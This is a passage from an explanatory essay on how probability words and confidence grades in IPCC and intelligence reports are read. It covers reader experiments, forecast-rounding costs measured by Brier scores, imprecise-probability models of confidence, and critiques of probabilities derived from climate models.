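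The researchers concluded from this that an author could write "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for another, and readers would see that the second was more probable and more precisely known. Ranges like these convey some of what the IPCC uses confidence levels for, without a second vocabulary. However, a wide range doesn't show why it is wide, and an author with weak evidence could still print a narrow one.

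Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who reported on the 2014 study for SciDev.Net, that the IPCC's message risked being "diluted" because most readers interpret its terms conservatively. Two Indian authors of IPCC reports disagreed with each other about his proposal. A reasonable argument for using words alone is that scientists who would each choose a different number can agree on "likely". But Kent's board also reached agreement this way, with a phrase that hid how far apart its members were. Printing the IPCC's own range would not require further agreement, since authors who choose "likely" have already committed themselves to at least 66%.

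### Fitting the scale to its readers

Budescu has also argued that the IPCC should move the boundaries of its numerical ranges to match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used the American answers from the multi-country survey to build two alternative scales. Respondents had given a best estimate, a lowest value and a highest value for each term, presented outside any sentence.

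For the first scale, the researchers plotted everyone's best estimates for each term and put the boundary between two neighbouring terms where their distributions crossed. For the second, they used each person's three answers for a term to draw a curve showing how well every probability fitted it, with the peak at the best estimate. They then averaged the curves for each term and assigned each probability to the term that fitted it best.

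| Term | IPCC | From best estimates | From curves of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The new scales were then checked against British and Australian respondents' interpretations of the IPCC's sentences. Only 27% of British and 25% of Australian estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges, even though the respondents had the IPCC's table in front of them. Between 41% and 50% fell inside the new scales' ranges, depending on the country and the method.

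The improvement is real, but some of it arises because a range of 65 to 100% is easier to match than one of 90 to 100%. An author who switched to the first new scale would have to call a 70% chance "very likely", and could no longer use that term to distinguish it from a 97% chance. "Likely" would cover some outcomes with less than a 50% chance. The IPCC kept its 2010 note unchanged so that its reports would stay comparable with earlier ones, and a new scale would end that comparability. Printing numbers beside the existing terms avoids these problems and, in the multi-country study, brought most of the same benefit.

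Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, asking 34 Canadians how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases. They built scales from the answers and tested them on 27 British analysts. These scales also matched the analysts' understanding better than the official American and British scales of the time. The samples are small, but the results suggest that professionals don't automatically adopt the meanings their agencies set.

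### Severe outcomes

An official scale gives a word the same range for every kind of outcome, but readers interpret the word differently depending on what it describes. If a leaflet calls both headaches and blindness "unlikely" side effects of a drug, most people will probably picture a smaller chance of blindness, because they know blindness is rarer. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that people's interpretations depended on how common they thought an event was and on how severe it was. These two influences are hard to separate because severe illnesses tend to be rare, and their rarity can lower the probability people infer while their severity raises it.

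Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, avoided this problem by varying how bad an event's consequences would be without making the event seem rarer or more common. Their participants gave the same words higher probabilities when the outcome was severe. If this holds for the engineer's dam, people will take her "unlikely" to mean a greater chance of failure when the dam is above a town than when it is above fields. One plausible explanation is that people lean towards the higher figure out of caution, because they stand to lose far more by underestimating the chance of a disaster than by overestimating it.

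Budescu and colleagues cite *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) for evidence that writers and readers interpret probability words differently and that their interpretations vary with the severity of the event. Patt and Schrag suspected that this could lead the public to underestimate the IPCC's probabilities. Readers who expect people to use stronger words about disasters might discount those words to allow for exaggeration, even when an author has followed the IPCC's table and hasn't exaggerated.

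The severity of an outcome could shift how readers interpret a probability word in either direction. A cautious reader might take it to mean a higher probability, while a reader who thinks the writer is being dramatic might take it to mean a lower one. In the Illinois data, readers mostly interpreted the same term similarly across sentences, but the researchers hadn't chosen those sentences to differ in severity. An author can't correct for severity by choosing a slightly weaker or stronger word, because nobody knows how large the correction should be. A printed percentage leaves less room for either adjustment.

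### Negative words

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still leave readers with different impressions. Suppose the engineer thinks her dam has a 20% chance of failing. If she writes that there is "a small chance" of failure, she would naturally go on to say why it might happen, perhaps because the walls are old. If she writes that failure is "unlikely", she would naturally go on to say why it probably won't happen, perhaps because the concrete is sound. Psychologists call a phrase positive if it draws attention to the event occurring, as "a small chance" does, and negative if it draws attention to the event not occurring, as "unlikely" does. They call this property directionality.

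Every IPCC term for a probability below about a third is negative: "unlikely", "very unlikely", "extremely unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". An author warning of a 20% chance of disaster therefore has to either give a number or use a word that sounds reassuring. The British intelligence scale has a positive phrase, "realistic possibility", but it covers only chances just below even.

In a 2025 *Nature Climate Change* paper, psychologist Marie Juanchich and her colleagues tested the IPCC's low-probability terms using responses from more than 4,000 UK residents (Euronews, 2025). The IPCC uses these terms for events like a very large rise in sea level. Juanchich found that the terms frame the outcome negatively and that people associate them with phrases they use in everyday conversation to disagree or express doubt. The researchers argue that the IPCC may therefore be unintentionally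 eroding trust in science. A reader may conclude that scientists doubt the research behind a warning, when the IPCC means only that the event has less than a one-in-three chance of happening.

This error differs from those in the earlier experiments, because a reader could know that "unlikely" means up to 33% and still think the science is weak. It resembles the confusion between "low confidence" and low probability, except that here the reader mistakes a low probability for weak evidence. Euronews gave no effect sizes, so its report supports the direction of the effect on trust but not its size.

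The effect should also depend on which outcome the author describes. "It is unlikely that the sea will rise by less than half a metre" uses a negative word but draws attention to a larger rise. "A small chance" of disaster draws attention to the disaster, so switching to that phrase would not make the report neutral either. The IPCC's mandate is to inform governments without steering them, so a percentage seems safer than either phrase.

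Negative terms may also be harder to put a number on. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people translate negative phrases into numbers less precisely than positive ones, regardless of any difference in the average. It also cites *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and Wills), an online experiment with 924 people using the American intelligence scale, in which readers kept less closely to the official meanings when the terms were negative. But the gap was small in the multi-country IPCC study, where 16% of answers were correct for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely" with the table alone. The impression "unlikely" gives therefore seems to be a stronger objection to it than any special difficulty in matching it to a range.

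### Language models as readers

Many people now learn about risk reports from language models, so it matters how these models handle the same words. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, ten times each, to put a number on eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher figures. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. There was weak evidence that the models inflated "unlikely" and "improbable" more than their positive counterparts, by about two percentage points. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the reverse step, from predictions to words. It gave nine models, most of them small, simulated predictions and asked them to choose from seven terms like the IPCC's.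 The models usually chose the same term when they saw the same prediction again, but they scored poorly on matching stronger terms to higher probabilities and on using the whole scale. They did even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was, and giving them the summary statistics did not fix this. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own uncertainty words, taken in their usual human meanings, help to identify its wrong answers. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 they helped in seven of eight tests, but on a set of school mathematics problems GPT-4o's words were a worse guide than chance. A model that summarises a report in words could therefore add its own errors to the reader's, and copying the printed percentage leaves less room for this.

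### What rounding costs a forecaster

Precise numbers are only worth printing if forecasters can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. Kent and the UK government both doubted that analysts' evidence usually supports such fine distinctions. Researchers can test this by rounding forecasts with known outcomes to a verbal scale and checking whether they become less accurate.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A forecaster's score is the average squared difference between her stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

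Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 6% chance, and six of them happen. Her squared error is (1 − 0.06)², or 0.8836, for each of those six and 0.06², or 0.0036, for each of the other 94. Her score is the average, 0.0564, and lower is better. Now suppose her agency lets her report only a term from the American intelligence scale. Her 6% becomes "very unlikely", which covers 5 to 20%, and a reader who takes the midpoint will use 12.5%. The squared error is now 0.7656 for each event that happened and 0.0156 for each of the others, for an average of 0.0606. Rounding has made her score about 7.5% worse.

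The loss follows a simple rule. If events to which she gives probability *p* happen with frequency *p*, and readers use *r* instead, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)².

The first part reflects how unpredictable the events are and would be the same however she reported her forecasts. The second is the amount that rounding adds, here 0.065², or about 0.0042. Because the distance is squared, small amounts of rounding add very little. Rounding a forecast of 62% to the midpoint of "likely" (67.5%) makes the score only about 1.3% worse. Rounding can raise scores by a larger percentage for forecasters who can often justify probabilities near 0 or 100%, because their scores are low to begin with.

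Rounding can never help a perfectly calibrated forecaster, but it might help real ones. If someone's choice between 62% and 67% is just noise, rounding both to the same midpoint could remove some of that noise and improve their score. People who dismiss precise estimates as false precision should expect this improvement.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how rounding numerical forecasts to verbal categories affects their accuracy. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, for events whose outcomes were known. They divided the probability scale into bands that matched common verbal expressions, including those that US intelligence analysts use, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. They then compared the Brier scores before and after.

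The forecasts consistently became less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, on forecasts made shortly before the outcome or on the choice of scoring rule. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, as one would expect if their fine distinctions carried real information. This contradicts the view that detail beyond a few broad categories is arbitrary, at least for questions like these. It does not rule out verbal scales, because the typical forecaster lost only a little accuracy with a seven-step scale.

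The same formula also measures the effect of misreading. Suppose an IPCC author puts an event at 5%, is well calibrated, and writes "very unlikely". The unavoidable part of the score is 0.0475. Among Illinois readers who saw no percentage in the sentence, the median reading of the term was 33%, which adds 0.28², or about 0.078. With the percentage printed, the median was 17%, which adds about 0.014. Even that is more than three times what rounding added to the score of the forecaster with her 6%. On these figures, an agency would improve its readers' accuracy much more by making sure they see its ranges than by dividing the ranges more finely.

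### Rare and unprecedented events

The tournament questions had clear answers that arrived soon enough for the researchers to score them. The result held for longer time horizons, but even those fell within the life of a tournament question. Researchers could find out who was good at forecasting, and participants could learn from their mistakes. None of this applies to a disaster that has never happened and might happen once in the next fifty years. Without outcomes to score, nobody can tell whether the difference between one expert's 6% and another's 12% reflects knowledge or temperament.

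Probability estimates for rare events would be hard to check even with long records. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster reports 1%. By the formula above, her average Brier score rises by less than 0.0001. Hardly anyone would notice that difference in a tournament, but a government might prepare very differently for a risk ten times as large. Researchers would need thousands of comparable cases to check whether events given a 0.1% chance happen once in a thousand times. Good scores on questions in the middle of the scale therefore offer little assurance about estimates at the bottom.

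The experiments on readers also have a gap at very low probabilities. The IPCC studies by Budescu and his colleagues concentrated on four common terms, the lowest of which covers everything below 10%. They did not test "exceptionally unlikely", or whether readers take one chance in ten thousand more seriously than one in a million. Unprecedented events are also hard to define. The Illinois experiment included the IPCC's statement that a major system of ocean currents was very unlikely to undergo a "large abrupt transition" this century. Budescu and colleagues pointed out that two readers who agree about "very unlikely" may still disagree about such a statement because they have different transitions in mind. They advised defining the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it.

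The case for printing numbers next to words does not depend on having a record of past events. Readers in 24 countries came closer to the intended meaning when they saw the range, and there is no obvious reason this would change when the subject is a collapsing ice sheet or an AI catastrophe. If an expert believes that the chance of disaster is between 2% and 15%, "very unlikely (2–15%)" would convey that more reliably than the term alone, though the IPCC's table stops "very unlikely" at 10%. The tournament results cannot show whether an expert on such a subject has good reason to say 2–15% instead of 0.1–40%.

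## What a confidence grade adds to a probability

A range printed next to "likely" shows what probability the author means, but not how well supported it is. The IPCC uses confidence grades for that. In 2013, Working Group I judged it "likely", with "medium confidence", that 1983–2012 had been the Northern Hemisphere's warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years. It isn't obvious how readers should interpret "medium confidence". If the group doubted that the chance was at least two in three, it could have written "more likely than not". Since it kept "likely" and added a grade, the grade ought to convey something that a probability word can't.

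The 2010 guidance note says that confidence reflects evidence and agreement and is not a probability. Readers have to work out for themselves what a confidence grade adds to a stated probability. They could reasonably take it as the chance that the probability is right, a description of the evidence, or a warning that the probability may change. Each interpretation works in some cases but not in others.

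### Confidence as a second probability

The IPCC took this view in its 2005 guide, and in some situations it makes sense to give a probability for a probability. Suppose a gambler draws a coin from a bag. He knows that nine in ten of the coins land heads 70% of the time and that the rest land heads 20% of the time. He can say he is 90% sure that his coin has a 70% chance of landing heads.

But if he has to bet on the next toss, he'll combine the two. His probability of heads is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%, or 65%, and then he no longer needs the 90%. The engineer did the same when she merged her model's 2.5% with her guess of 40%. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017), a study of how decision makers could use IPCC findings, showed that the problem is general. Suppose someone calculates an action's expected benefit under several probability estimates, then averages the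 results, weighting each by her confidence in the estimate. She will always choose as if she held the single averaged probability. She could never prefer betting on a coin she had seen tossed a thousand times to making the same bet on a coin she knew nothing about, though many people do prefer it and don't seem foolish for doing so.

This reading also undermines the probability word. If "likely (medium confidence)" means, on the 2005 definition, a 50% chance that the true probability is 66% or more, there is also a 50% chance that it is below 66%, perhaps as low as zero. The overall probability is then somewhere between 33% and 83%, and an author who believed that shouldn't have written "likely" at all. (The IPCC authors who moved their answers towards 50% when Kause and colleagues showed them "medium confidence" may have been doing a rough version of this sum.)

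It is also unclear where the second probability would come from. Bradley and colleagues point out that someone who has trouble giving a precise probability for an event will hardly find it easier to give precise weights to rival probabilities.

### Confidence as a report on the evidence

The 2010 note fits better with the idea that a grade describes the evidence. Bradley and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which one coin is untested and another has been tossed a thousand times, landing heads about half the time. Anyone asked for a number would probably say 50% for both, but only the second figure is based on test results. The two figures differ in what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the "weight" of the evidence. Similarly, the IPCC gave a range of 1.5–4.5°C for climate sensitivity in 1990 and again in 2013, when scientists had much better reasons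 to believe it. A confidence grade can record that improvement even though the range stayed the same.

Confidence in a probability must depend on more than the amount of evidence behind it. Bradley and colleagues compare a panel of coin experts who all say 50% with a panel in which half say 0% and half say 100%. Both panels average 50% and may have studied the same coin, but most people would trust the first panel's figure more. The IPCC allows for this by counting agreement as well as evidence.

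In a harder case, the grade changes although the evidence and the experts stay the same. Suppose the engineer writes that the dam's gates are "very unlikely" to jam, meaning a chance of up to 10%, and has medium confidence in this. A colleague suggests that "unlikely", which allows up to 33%, would be easier to defend. She agrees, changes the term, and raises her confidence to high. Both versions are honest, and she has read nothing new, so her grade must describe how well the evidence supports a particular range rather than the evidence alone.

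The dam's owner would also struggle to act on a grade that only described the evidence. If he learns that the evidence for a 10% chance of failure is poor, he still doesn't know whether to prepare for 1% or 40%.

### Confidence as a forecast of movement

The UK government partly intends its rating for "soundness and stability" to work this way. The idea fits both the champagne house, whose 10% estimate barely changes when one more bottle bursts, and the designer of the untried dam, whose 10% estimate nearly doubles after one failure.

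A forecast of this kind can't include the direction of the change. The designer's figure rises to about 18% if the next dam fails and falls to about 9% if it holds. She expects failure one time in ten, so the average of her possible future figures is 0.1 × 18.2% + 0.9 × 9.1%, which is 10% again. If she expected new evidence to raise her figure on average, she should have raised it already. Readers who see "low confidence" can therefore prepare for a larger change but have no reason to expect an increase.

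An estimate based on excellent evidence can still change a lot. Suppose a town has a century of records in which it rained on half of all the first days of June. In January, a forecaster uses them to give a 50% chance of rain on the coming 1 June, and she could hardly have better evidence. By the evening of 31 May, her estimate will probably be 5% or 95%. An estimate based on weak evidence can also stay the same. A historian may give a 50% chance that a medieval king died of poison, based on one unreliable chronicle. If the body and all the other records are lost, his estimate may never change.

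How far an estimate moves depends on how much evidence there is now and what evidence is still to come. Authors could describe the evidence they expect and how it might change the estimate. For example, a dam's owner would find "A survey next year could raise this probability to 40% if it finds seepage" far more useful than "low confidence".

The IPCC's record suggests a better version of this reading, that a high grade may be a forecast that the statement will still hold even if the best estimate shifts. In 2013 the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In 2021 it narrowed the "likely" range to 2.5–4°C. The estimate had moved, but the earlier statement was still true, because a value that is likely to be in the narrower range is at least as likely to be in the wider range that contains it. A statement is more likely to hold in this way if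 its range is wide.

### Two places to express one doubt

IPCC authors who doubt a calculation can either weaken the probability word or lower the confidence grade. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) describes examples of both. In 2013, Working Group I estimated that greenhouse gases had caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. It took this range from two studies whose statistics would have justified "very likely", but wrote "likely" because it knew the statistics left out some sources of error. In the same report, the scientists who assessed climate sensitivity judged a value above 6°C "very unlikely" and expressed their doubts by adding "medium confidence".

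Readers who see only "likely" can't tell whether the calculation gave 70%, or gave 90% and the authors lowered it to allow for doubt. If the authors have already lowered the probability, adding "medium confidence" may count the same doubt twice.

Researchers have criticized the relationship between the scales for almost two decades. Risbey and Kandlikar did so in 2007, when the confidence levels still had numbers, and Aven and Renn still found problems in 2015, after the IPCC had removed them. Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, argued that even a charitable interpretation of the scheme has three substantial conceptual problems, which point to untenable assumptions about how to combine evidence. Harris (2021), in a thesis also called *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, found no valid interpretation of "confidence" and "likelihood" that fits the IPCC's own instructions.

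Katharine Mach and colleagues, many of whom had helped write the 2010 note, largely accepted the complaint in 2017. They found that chapter teams in the fifth assessment had related the two scales in different ways, perhaps out of necessity, and often without explaining how. According to Dethier, they stated more explicitly than the note had that confidence measures how well scientists understand a subject. But they also wanted the IPCC to rely less on confidence. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical paper on a rival proposal, says they planned to eliminate the confidence scale altogether.

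Reporting only probabilities would end the double counting, but readers could no longer tell Popper's two coins apart. Knight thought that people's actions depend as much on their confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. A government choosing between two flood defences with the same estimated chance of working would surely want to know that one estimate rests on fifty studies and the other on two.

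Dethier offers a less drastic solution. If authors are reasonably sure that a missing factor would weaken the support for a finding, they should change the probability. If they can't tell what effect it would have, they should leave the probability alone and lower the confidence. For example, seepage can only make the dam weaker, so the engineer was right to raise her model's 2.5%. If she suspects that her instrument misreads the strength of the concrete but doesn't know in which direction, she should lower the confidence grade instead. This rule is sensible and would prevent most double counting, but Dethier admits that not every published finding will fit it, because IPCC authors vary so much in their practice.

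### Nested sets of probabilities

Bradley and colleagues would keep both scales and define how they fit together. They start from imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so the set gives each outcome a range from the lowest number assigned to the highest. The range for heads might be the single value 50% for the coin tossed a thousand times, and 0% to 100% for the untested coin.

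Some philosophers think a confidence grade is unnecessary. John Broome argues that climate policymakers should do their best with the probabilities they have and choose the action with the greatest expected value. Bradley and colleagues reply that policymakers may reasonably refuse to act on a guess made only to fill a gap in the evidence, especially when a lot is at stake.

But if a set includes every probability that the evidence doesn't strictly rule out, its ranges will often be too wide to be useful. So Bradley and colleagues use several sets, each inside the next. The smallest contains only the probability functions judged most plausible, and confidence that it includes the right one is lowest. Each larger set adds less plausible functions and receives a higher confidence grade. In one example, an agent's best estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow is 40–60%, which widens to 30–70%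 and then 10–90% as the confidence level rises.

If the sets are *L*₀ ⊂ *L*₁ ⊂ *L*₂, the range for an outcome *A* at level *i* is

[min *p*(*A*), max *p*(*A*)], taken over every function *p* in *L*ᵢ.

Each set contains the one before it, so the range can only widen or stay the same as confidence rises. Authors can therefore increase their confidence without doing any research, by giving a wider range. The engineer did this when she changed "very unlikely (medium confidence)" to "unlikely (high confidence)".

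The model also explains how two of the 2013 findings on climate sensitivity can be compatible. One was that the value was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence), and the other was that it was "very unlikely" above 6°C (medium confidence). "Likely" means a chance of at least two-thirds, so the first finding should imply, also with high confidence, that the chance of a value above 6°C is at most one-third. Values above 6°C therefore seem to have two different confidence grades. With nested sets, both grades can hold, because the chance is at most 10% with medium confidence and at most about a third with high confidence. Bradley and colleagues roughly reproduced all the published findings by drawing a few probability curves, some in a smaller set and others only in a larger one.

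### A decision that depends on the level chosen

Bradley and colleagues take the model's decision rule from earlier work by Hill. The more someone stands to lose, the more confidence they should demand in the probabilities they act on, and so the wider the range they should use.

Suppose the engineer gives three nested ranges for the chance that a dam fails in the next fifty years. One such dam stands above fields, where a failure would cost £20 million and strengthening the wall would cost £3 million. An identical dam stands above a town, where both costs are ten times as high. Strengthening removes the risk completely. These numbers are illustrative.

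| Confidence | Chance of failure | Highest expected loss, fields | Highest expected loss, town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8–12% | £2.4m | £24m |
| Medium | 5–20% | £4m | £40m |
| High | 2–40% | £8m | £80m |

An owner who used a single probability of 10% would strengthen neither dam, since the expected losses of £2 million and £20 million are each less than the cost of strengthening that dam. Multiplying all the costs by ten does not change that comparison.

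The engineer gave both owners the same ranges. Suppose that each owner follows a cautious rule called maximin expected utility. He works out the worst expected result of each action across the range he is using, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad. For the dam above the fields, the stakes are modest, so the owner decides that low confidence is enough. His highest expected loss from doing nothing is £2.4 million, less than the £3 million cost of strengthening the wall, so he does nothing. The owner of the dam above the town demands at least medium confidence. His highest expected loss from doing nothing is £40 million, more than the £30 million cost of strengthening, so he strengthens the wall.

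The rule captures something that ordinary expected value misses, but it requires deciding how much confidence a possible loss of £200 million demands, and the engineer can't decide that for the owners. Hill's model has a setting for this that reflects the decision maker's cautiousness, and people can reasonably disagree about where to put it.

They can also disagree about how much weight to give the worst case. Under maximin with high confidence, the town dam's owner would pay up to £80 million for strengthening because of a 40% figure that the engineer finds much less plausible than 10%. A less pessimistic rule averages the best and worst expected results in the range. If the owner gives them equal weight, his expected loss is £25 million with medium confidence and £42 million with high confidence, so he strengthens the dam only in the second case.

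People who ask for more confidence before acting often mean the opposite of what Hill means. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025) propose that scientific claims should pass a confidence threshold before they are used to support near-term adaptation to climate change. In their *Responses to Community Comments*, they object to including processes that nobody yet understands well enough to make robust, quantitative projections. If the engineer left out seepage on these grounds, the top of her range would fall and the town would look safer. Under Hill's rule, demanding more confidence widens the range, which brings the poorly understood danger back in.

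### Where the sets would come from

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* contains a detailed argument that the IPCC could not apply this model coherently. The argument concerns what the probability functions in the sets are supposed to represent.

If the probability functions represented real chances, like the biases of the coins in the gambler's bag, confidence could coherently be the authors' credence that the right function is in the set. But climate sensitivity isn't the result of a toss, so there is no true chance for the sets to contain. The curves that scientists publish for it mostly describe their own ignorance. Some come from repeated runs like the engineer's, with different values for uncertain quantities such as the effect of airborne particles on the climate.

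The functions might instead represent beliefs that the authors could reasonably hold given all the evidence. This is closer to what the IPCC needs, but hardly anyone has worked out such beliefs. One of the first ambitious attempts to combine the lines of evidence on climate sensitivity into one probability distribution came only in 2020, and scientists have done far less of this work on variables such as monsoon rainfall. Even with a full set of reasonable beliefs, authors would have no agreed way to rank them by plausibility. Every function in the set would also rest on the same evidence, so no part of the set could have more weight of evidence behind it than another, although Bradley and colleagues have said that confidence measures something like Keynes's weight.

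Authors could avoid that last problem by using some of the evidence for the lowest confidence level and more for each higher level. But then the sets needn't be nested. For example, the first few studies might support a chance of 30–50%, and the full evidence a chance of 5–15%.

A third possibility is to sort the curves that researchers have already published, but each study usually covers only part of the evidence. Suppose authors start from even odds on whether climate sensitivity is below 2°C, and that either of two independent studies alone would lower their probability to 10%. If they combine the two properly, they get odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. If they instead put both published figures in a set, they get 10%, which is too high because neither figure reflects the evidence from both studies.

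Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply to a published comment that seems to make the same case. They defend trading precision for confidence and blame resistance to it on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC. They add that they never committed to one procedure for producing the grades, and that the sixth assessment used a version of the one their critic had in mind.

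They are right about the trade-off. From a single sample, a pollster can be more confident that a party's support is between 40% and 50% than that it is between 44% and 46%. The objection about identical evidence therefore counts against calling confidence the weight of evidence, but not against attaching higher grades to wider ranges. However, the pollster has a formula for the width of the range at each level of confidence, whereas IPCC authors would have to use their judgment. Without shared criteria, one team could give "medium" confidence to the same range that another team gives "high". Bradley and colleagues accept that the IPCC would need a proper calibration scale for confidence, and leaving the procedure open doesn't supply one.

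### What the IPCC's probabilities measure

Dethier doubts that the IPCC's probabilities are either chances or beliefs. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC drew on three studies of how much people had warmed the planet by 2010–2019, compared with pre-industrial times. Each study gave a 5–95% range:

| Source | Warming caused by people |
|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues (Bayesian) | 0.89–1.17°C |
| Gillett and colleagues (classical) | 0.92–1.30°C |
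| Haustein and colleagues | 0.94–1.22°C |
| IPCC, "likely" range | 0.8–1.3°C |

The ranges don't all mean the same thing, although they look comparable. A Bayesian range contains the true value with 90% probability, given the data and the researchers' starting assumptions. A classical range comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true value 90% of the time in the long run. (Statisticians call the classical kind a "confidence interval", which is unrelated to the IPCC's confidence grades.) The IPCC took the smallest range that covered all three, with endpoints in tenths of a degree, and called it "likely", but that probability is neither an error rate nor anyone's degree of belief.

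Dethier therefore treats an IPCC likelihood as a score for how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to the authors' best method. A confidence grade then shows how far they trust that method. This account describes the authors' practice better than the nested sets do, and it explains why they need a grade at all, since every method relies on simplifications. But readers can't safely use these scores as probabilities in a decision. Dethier warns against doing so without extreme care, yet the owners of the two dams did so with the engineer's ranges. Their calculations make sense only if she is willing to say that the ranges express her own beliefs.

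That seems a reasonable thing to ask of her, and she could do it without a confidence scale. She could write: "Our model gives a 2.5% chance of failure but leaves out seepage. Allowing for seepage, we think the chance is 5–20%, and we can't rule out 40%." The owner would learn why the figure is uncertain, whether the missing factor raises or lowers it, and how high the chance of failure might be. "Unlikely (medium confidence)" would tell him none of this. For its most important findings, the IPCC could likewise report a narrow range and a wide one, as the nested sets allow, and explain the difference in a sentence. In the Illinois experiment, readers did notice how wide a printed range was.

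The wide range would still be the hardest part to defend. The engineer guessed the 40%, and an equally careful colleague could have guessed 25% or 70%.

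## The argument that numerical probabilities mislead

If equally careful engineers could guess 25%, 40% or 70%, perhaps none of them should publish a figure. Several philosophers and climate scientists take roughly this view of probabilities that come from models whose structure is in doubt. Their argument has three premises:

1. A probability from a model describes the world only if the model's structure is adequate, or if the probability allows for the error in that structure.
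2. Under deep uncertainty, neither condition holds.
3. People who receive the number act on it as if one of the conditions did hold.

The critics conclude that scientists should withhold such numerical probabilities or make weaker statements instead. This conclusion also requires an unstated premise, that the weaker statements would mislead people less. The critics have generally argued less carefully about this premise than about models.

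### Why an ensemble is not a sample

A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters can work out how far her result is likely to be from the true figure, because every voter had the same chance of selection. The models in a climate ensemble are not a random sample of all the models that scientists could have built. If 18 out of 20 models show London's summers getting drier, reporting a 90% chance of drier summers wrongly treats them as one.

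Each research centre builds its model to represent the climate as accurately as it can, but the centres tend to make the same mistakes because they use similar computers and similar science. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, give the example of mountains. Limited computing power restricts how finely the models can divide up the globe, so ranges like the Andes come out too low and too smooth. Agreement among the models is no evidence about anything they all get wrong, just as the engineer's repeated runs were no evidence about seepage.

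Scientists can also run one model many times with different settings, but then they have to decide how much weight to give each setting. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth illustrate the problem with a collector who knows only that a coin's diameter is between 1 and 5 cm. If she treats every diameter as equally probable, there is a 50% chance that the coin is less than 3 cm across. If she treats every area as equally probable, the chance is 33%. Climate modellers face the same choice when they describe how quickly ice drops out of a cloud. They can use its speed or the time it stays in the cloud, and treating every speed as equally probable makes some times more probable than others.

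The models' record on the past is also a reason for caution. In one ensemble, the models' average global temperatures for the twentieth century differed by as much as 3°C, although all of them showed warming. In another test, researchers compared 53 versions of a British model with observations of 32 climate variables. Averaged over the variables, each version was between 5 and 8 standard deviations from the observed mean. If the observations follow a bell curve, a gap of even 5 standard deviations should occur less than once in a million times. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth accept that the world is warming and that people are largely responsible, but they object to using a collection of flawed models to derive a probability for a particular place and decade.

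### The demon's fish pond

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being, now called Laplace's demon, who knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world and can calculate the whole future from them. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) gives the demon two apprentices who can calculate as well as he can. The senior apprentice knows the true laws but can't measure the present exactly. The freshman can't measure it exactly either, and his equation is also slightly wrong.

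The apprentices have to forecast how many fish are in a pond, as a share of the most it could hold. If this week's share is *r*, the freshman's equation gives next week's as

4*r*(1 − *r*).

The true law looks more complicated, but with the size of error that the paper uses, it reduces to a small correction. Call the freshman's answer *L*. The true value is

*L* − 0.02 × *L*(1 − *L*).

The correction is never more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity. Now suppose the pond starts exactly one-fifth full and the freshman knows this. The two equations give:

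| Week | Freshman's forecast | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

The freshman does well for about four weeks. By the eighth week, he expects a pond 40% full and finds it 93% full. His equation roughly doubles a small gap each week on average, so a gap of 0.005 can grow to more than 0.6 in seven weeks.

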